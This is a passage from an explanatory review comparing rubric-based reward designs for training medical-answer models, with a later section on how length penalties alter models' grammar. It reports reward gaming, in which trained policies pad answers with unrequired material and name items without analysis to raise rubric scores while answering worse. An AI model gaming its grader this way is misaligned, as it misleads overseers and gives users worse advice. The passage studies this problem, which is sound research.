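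The grouped criteria produced longer answers that were more appropriate, so length isn't the whole cause, but the comparison doesn't show that length is harmless. Even after the cut, answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Among the paper's reinforcement learning runs, those with a strong KL penalty had the shortest answers and the highest appropriateness. ProRubric with a moderate KL penalty, for example, averaged 4,900 characters and scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. The strongest penalty kept the policy so close to its starting point that it learned little, but this run still covered more than the untrained model.

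### Editing answers before training

Before any training, the paper also tested what each reward would encourage. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded the average change in reward, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one more item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
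| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With grouping, an answer no longer earns points just for mentioning a name, and ProRubric's failure clauses penalise including the needless test. But none of the rewards penalises deleting the key advice by much. Deleting it lowers the ProRubric score by 2.2 points, not much more than the change from a harmless paraphrase. This may be because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the group containing that advice, so they had no credit left to lose. When a group requires every criterion to be met, an answer earns almost no credit until it supplies the last missing item.

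The edits may also explain why ProRubric's answers still grew to 9,800 characters. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion required raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points, three times the gain from naming an item. ProRubric didn't remove this incentive. In a smaller comparison of 35 medical prompts, adding such material raised scores by 41.4 points under the weighted sum and 48.8 under ProRubric. It also made answers more likely to fail a separate redundancy check.

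ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, leaving it 17.3 points below the untrained model. The shortfall depends on the judge. With a second judge, related to the one used in training, the loss under the weighted sum was only 8.2 points. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's 80% of the time.

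Supervised fine-tuning did better on these medical measures. The same model, trained to imitate high-scoring answers from RubricHub, scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above its starting point, and roughly matched ProRubric on coverage. But its accuracy on medical exam questions fell by 5.7 points, while ProRubric's barely changed. A list of criteria can apparently help select good demonstrations even when training directly on the sum of those criteria works poorly.

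### Whether the two explanations conflict

Both papers find that training on coverage alone produces long answers that judges often like less than the untrained model's. They disagree about what is missing from the reward. Ryu and colleagues penalise unneeded text, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* stops minor criteria from making up for failure on a major one.

One result from FORK counts against the strongest version of the other paper's claim, that adding scores together is itself the problem. Ryu and colleagues tried replacing the F score with a simple average of precision and coverage. Precision reached 55.3%, slightly higher than with the F score, and coverage was 26.2%, still above the untrained model's 22.6%. A sum can evidently discourage padding if one of its terms penalises padding. But they didn't test that run for appropriateness, so the average may still have let minor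 advice make up for a missing decision.

FORK can make that mistake. Suppose someone trims the long sleep apnea answer to seven correct sentences, one for each criterion it meets. Its precision is 1, its coverage 0.7 and its *F*₁ score 0.82. A short answer that recommends the sleep test and meets four other criteria, with no unneeded sentences, scores only 0.67, so FORK would rank it below the answer that never mentions the test. ProRubric has the opposite weakness, because it can reduce the reward when essentials are missing but still rewards hundreds of words of extra material.

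Adding two general criteria barely helped Ryu and colleagues, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 by adding just one to the ordinary weighted sum. Under that criterion, an answer had to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The difference in results may be due to weight. The single criterion carried between 17% and 33% of the total, depending on the number of groups in the corresponding ProRubric version, while two average items in a RubricHub list of about 28 would carry 7%. Some improvement was also to be expected because the criterion nearly matched what the appropriateness score measures, and answers still averaged 10,600 characters.

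The explanations are therefore compatible, and the two methods could be combined by using ProRubric's groups to calculate the coverage part of FORK's score. Neither paper reports doing this. Their results can't show which method is better, because the papers used different models, token limits, judges and measures of success.

### When shorter text is harder to read

A policy can also shorten an answer by expressing the same content in fewer words. FORK can leave some of this shortening undone because it counts a long sentence and a short one equally, so padding isn't penalised if its sentence also makes a needed point. When Ryu and colleagues used lines instead of sentences as the units in a simpler version of their reward, answers averaged 5,775 characters instead of 4,312. A line can hold several sentences, so more surplus text can escape the penalty by sharing a line with a needed statement.

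In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) argue that pressure for dense text is making models' writing harder to follow. They counted constructions that earlier research has linked to reading difficulty, such as strings of three or more nouns, verbs made from nouns ("calendar it"), and clauses that omit an optional "that". The text came from 14 models and included 120 conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays. They compared it with human writing and with versions of the same text machine-translated into Japanese and back.

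All nine larger models used more rare word combinations than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally take a living one. Most models also used several difficult constructions more often than the translated versions did. But translation tends to replace unusual wording with common phrases, so distinctive human prose might show a similar difference. For conversation, the human comparison text was film and television subtitles, which are probably simpler than most written advice. No readers took part in these comparisons, so the difficulty of these constructions is inferred from earlier studies.

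A shorter text may be quicker to read even if each word takes more effort. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human articles with rewrites by language models. It found that the rewrites had a higher predicted reading time per word, but used fewer words and favoured faster reading overall.

To test the effect of a length penalty, Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. Each event had two correct wordings, and in most cases one was shorter. Since the content was fixed, the model could save tokens only by changing the grammar. With a length penalty and no KL penalty, it omitted "that" more than 98% of the time in the two training constructions where the word was optional. Without a length penalty, its preference for the shorter wording ranged from 0% to 100% across runs.

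The habit of dropping "that" spread to other phrases where the word is optional. It spread to only one of four unrelated choices of wording, and only without the KL penalty. This is good evidence that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but a sentence without "that" is rarely hard to read. The experiment also doesn't show that length penalties caused the style of the larger models, whose training Clark and colleagues couldn't examine. They think training on mathematics and code is a more likely source than human feedback, which tends to reward longer answers. The style can also improve between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons on the measures linked to difficulty.
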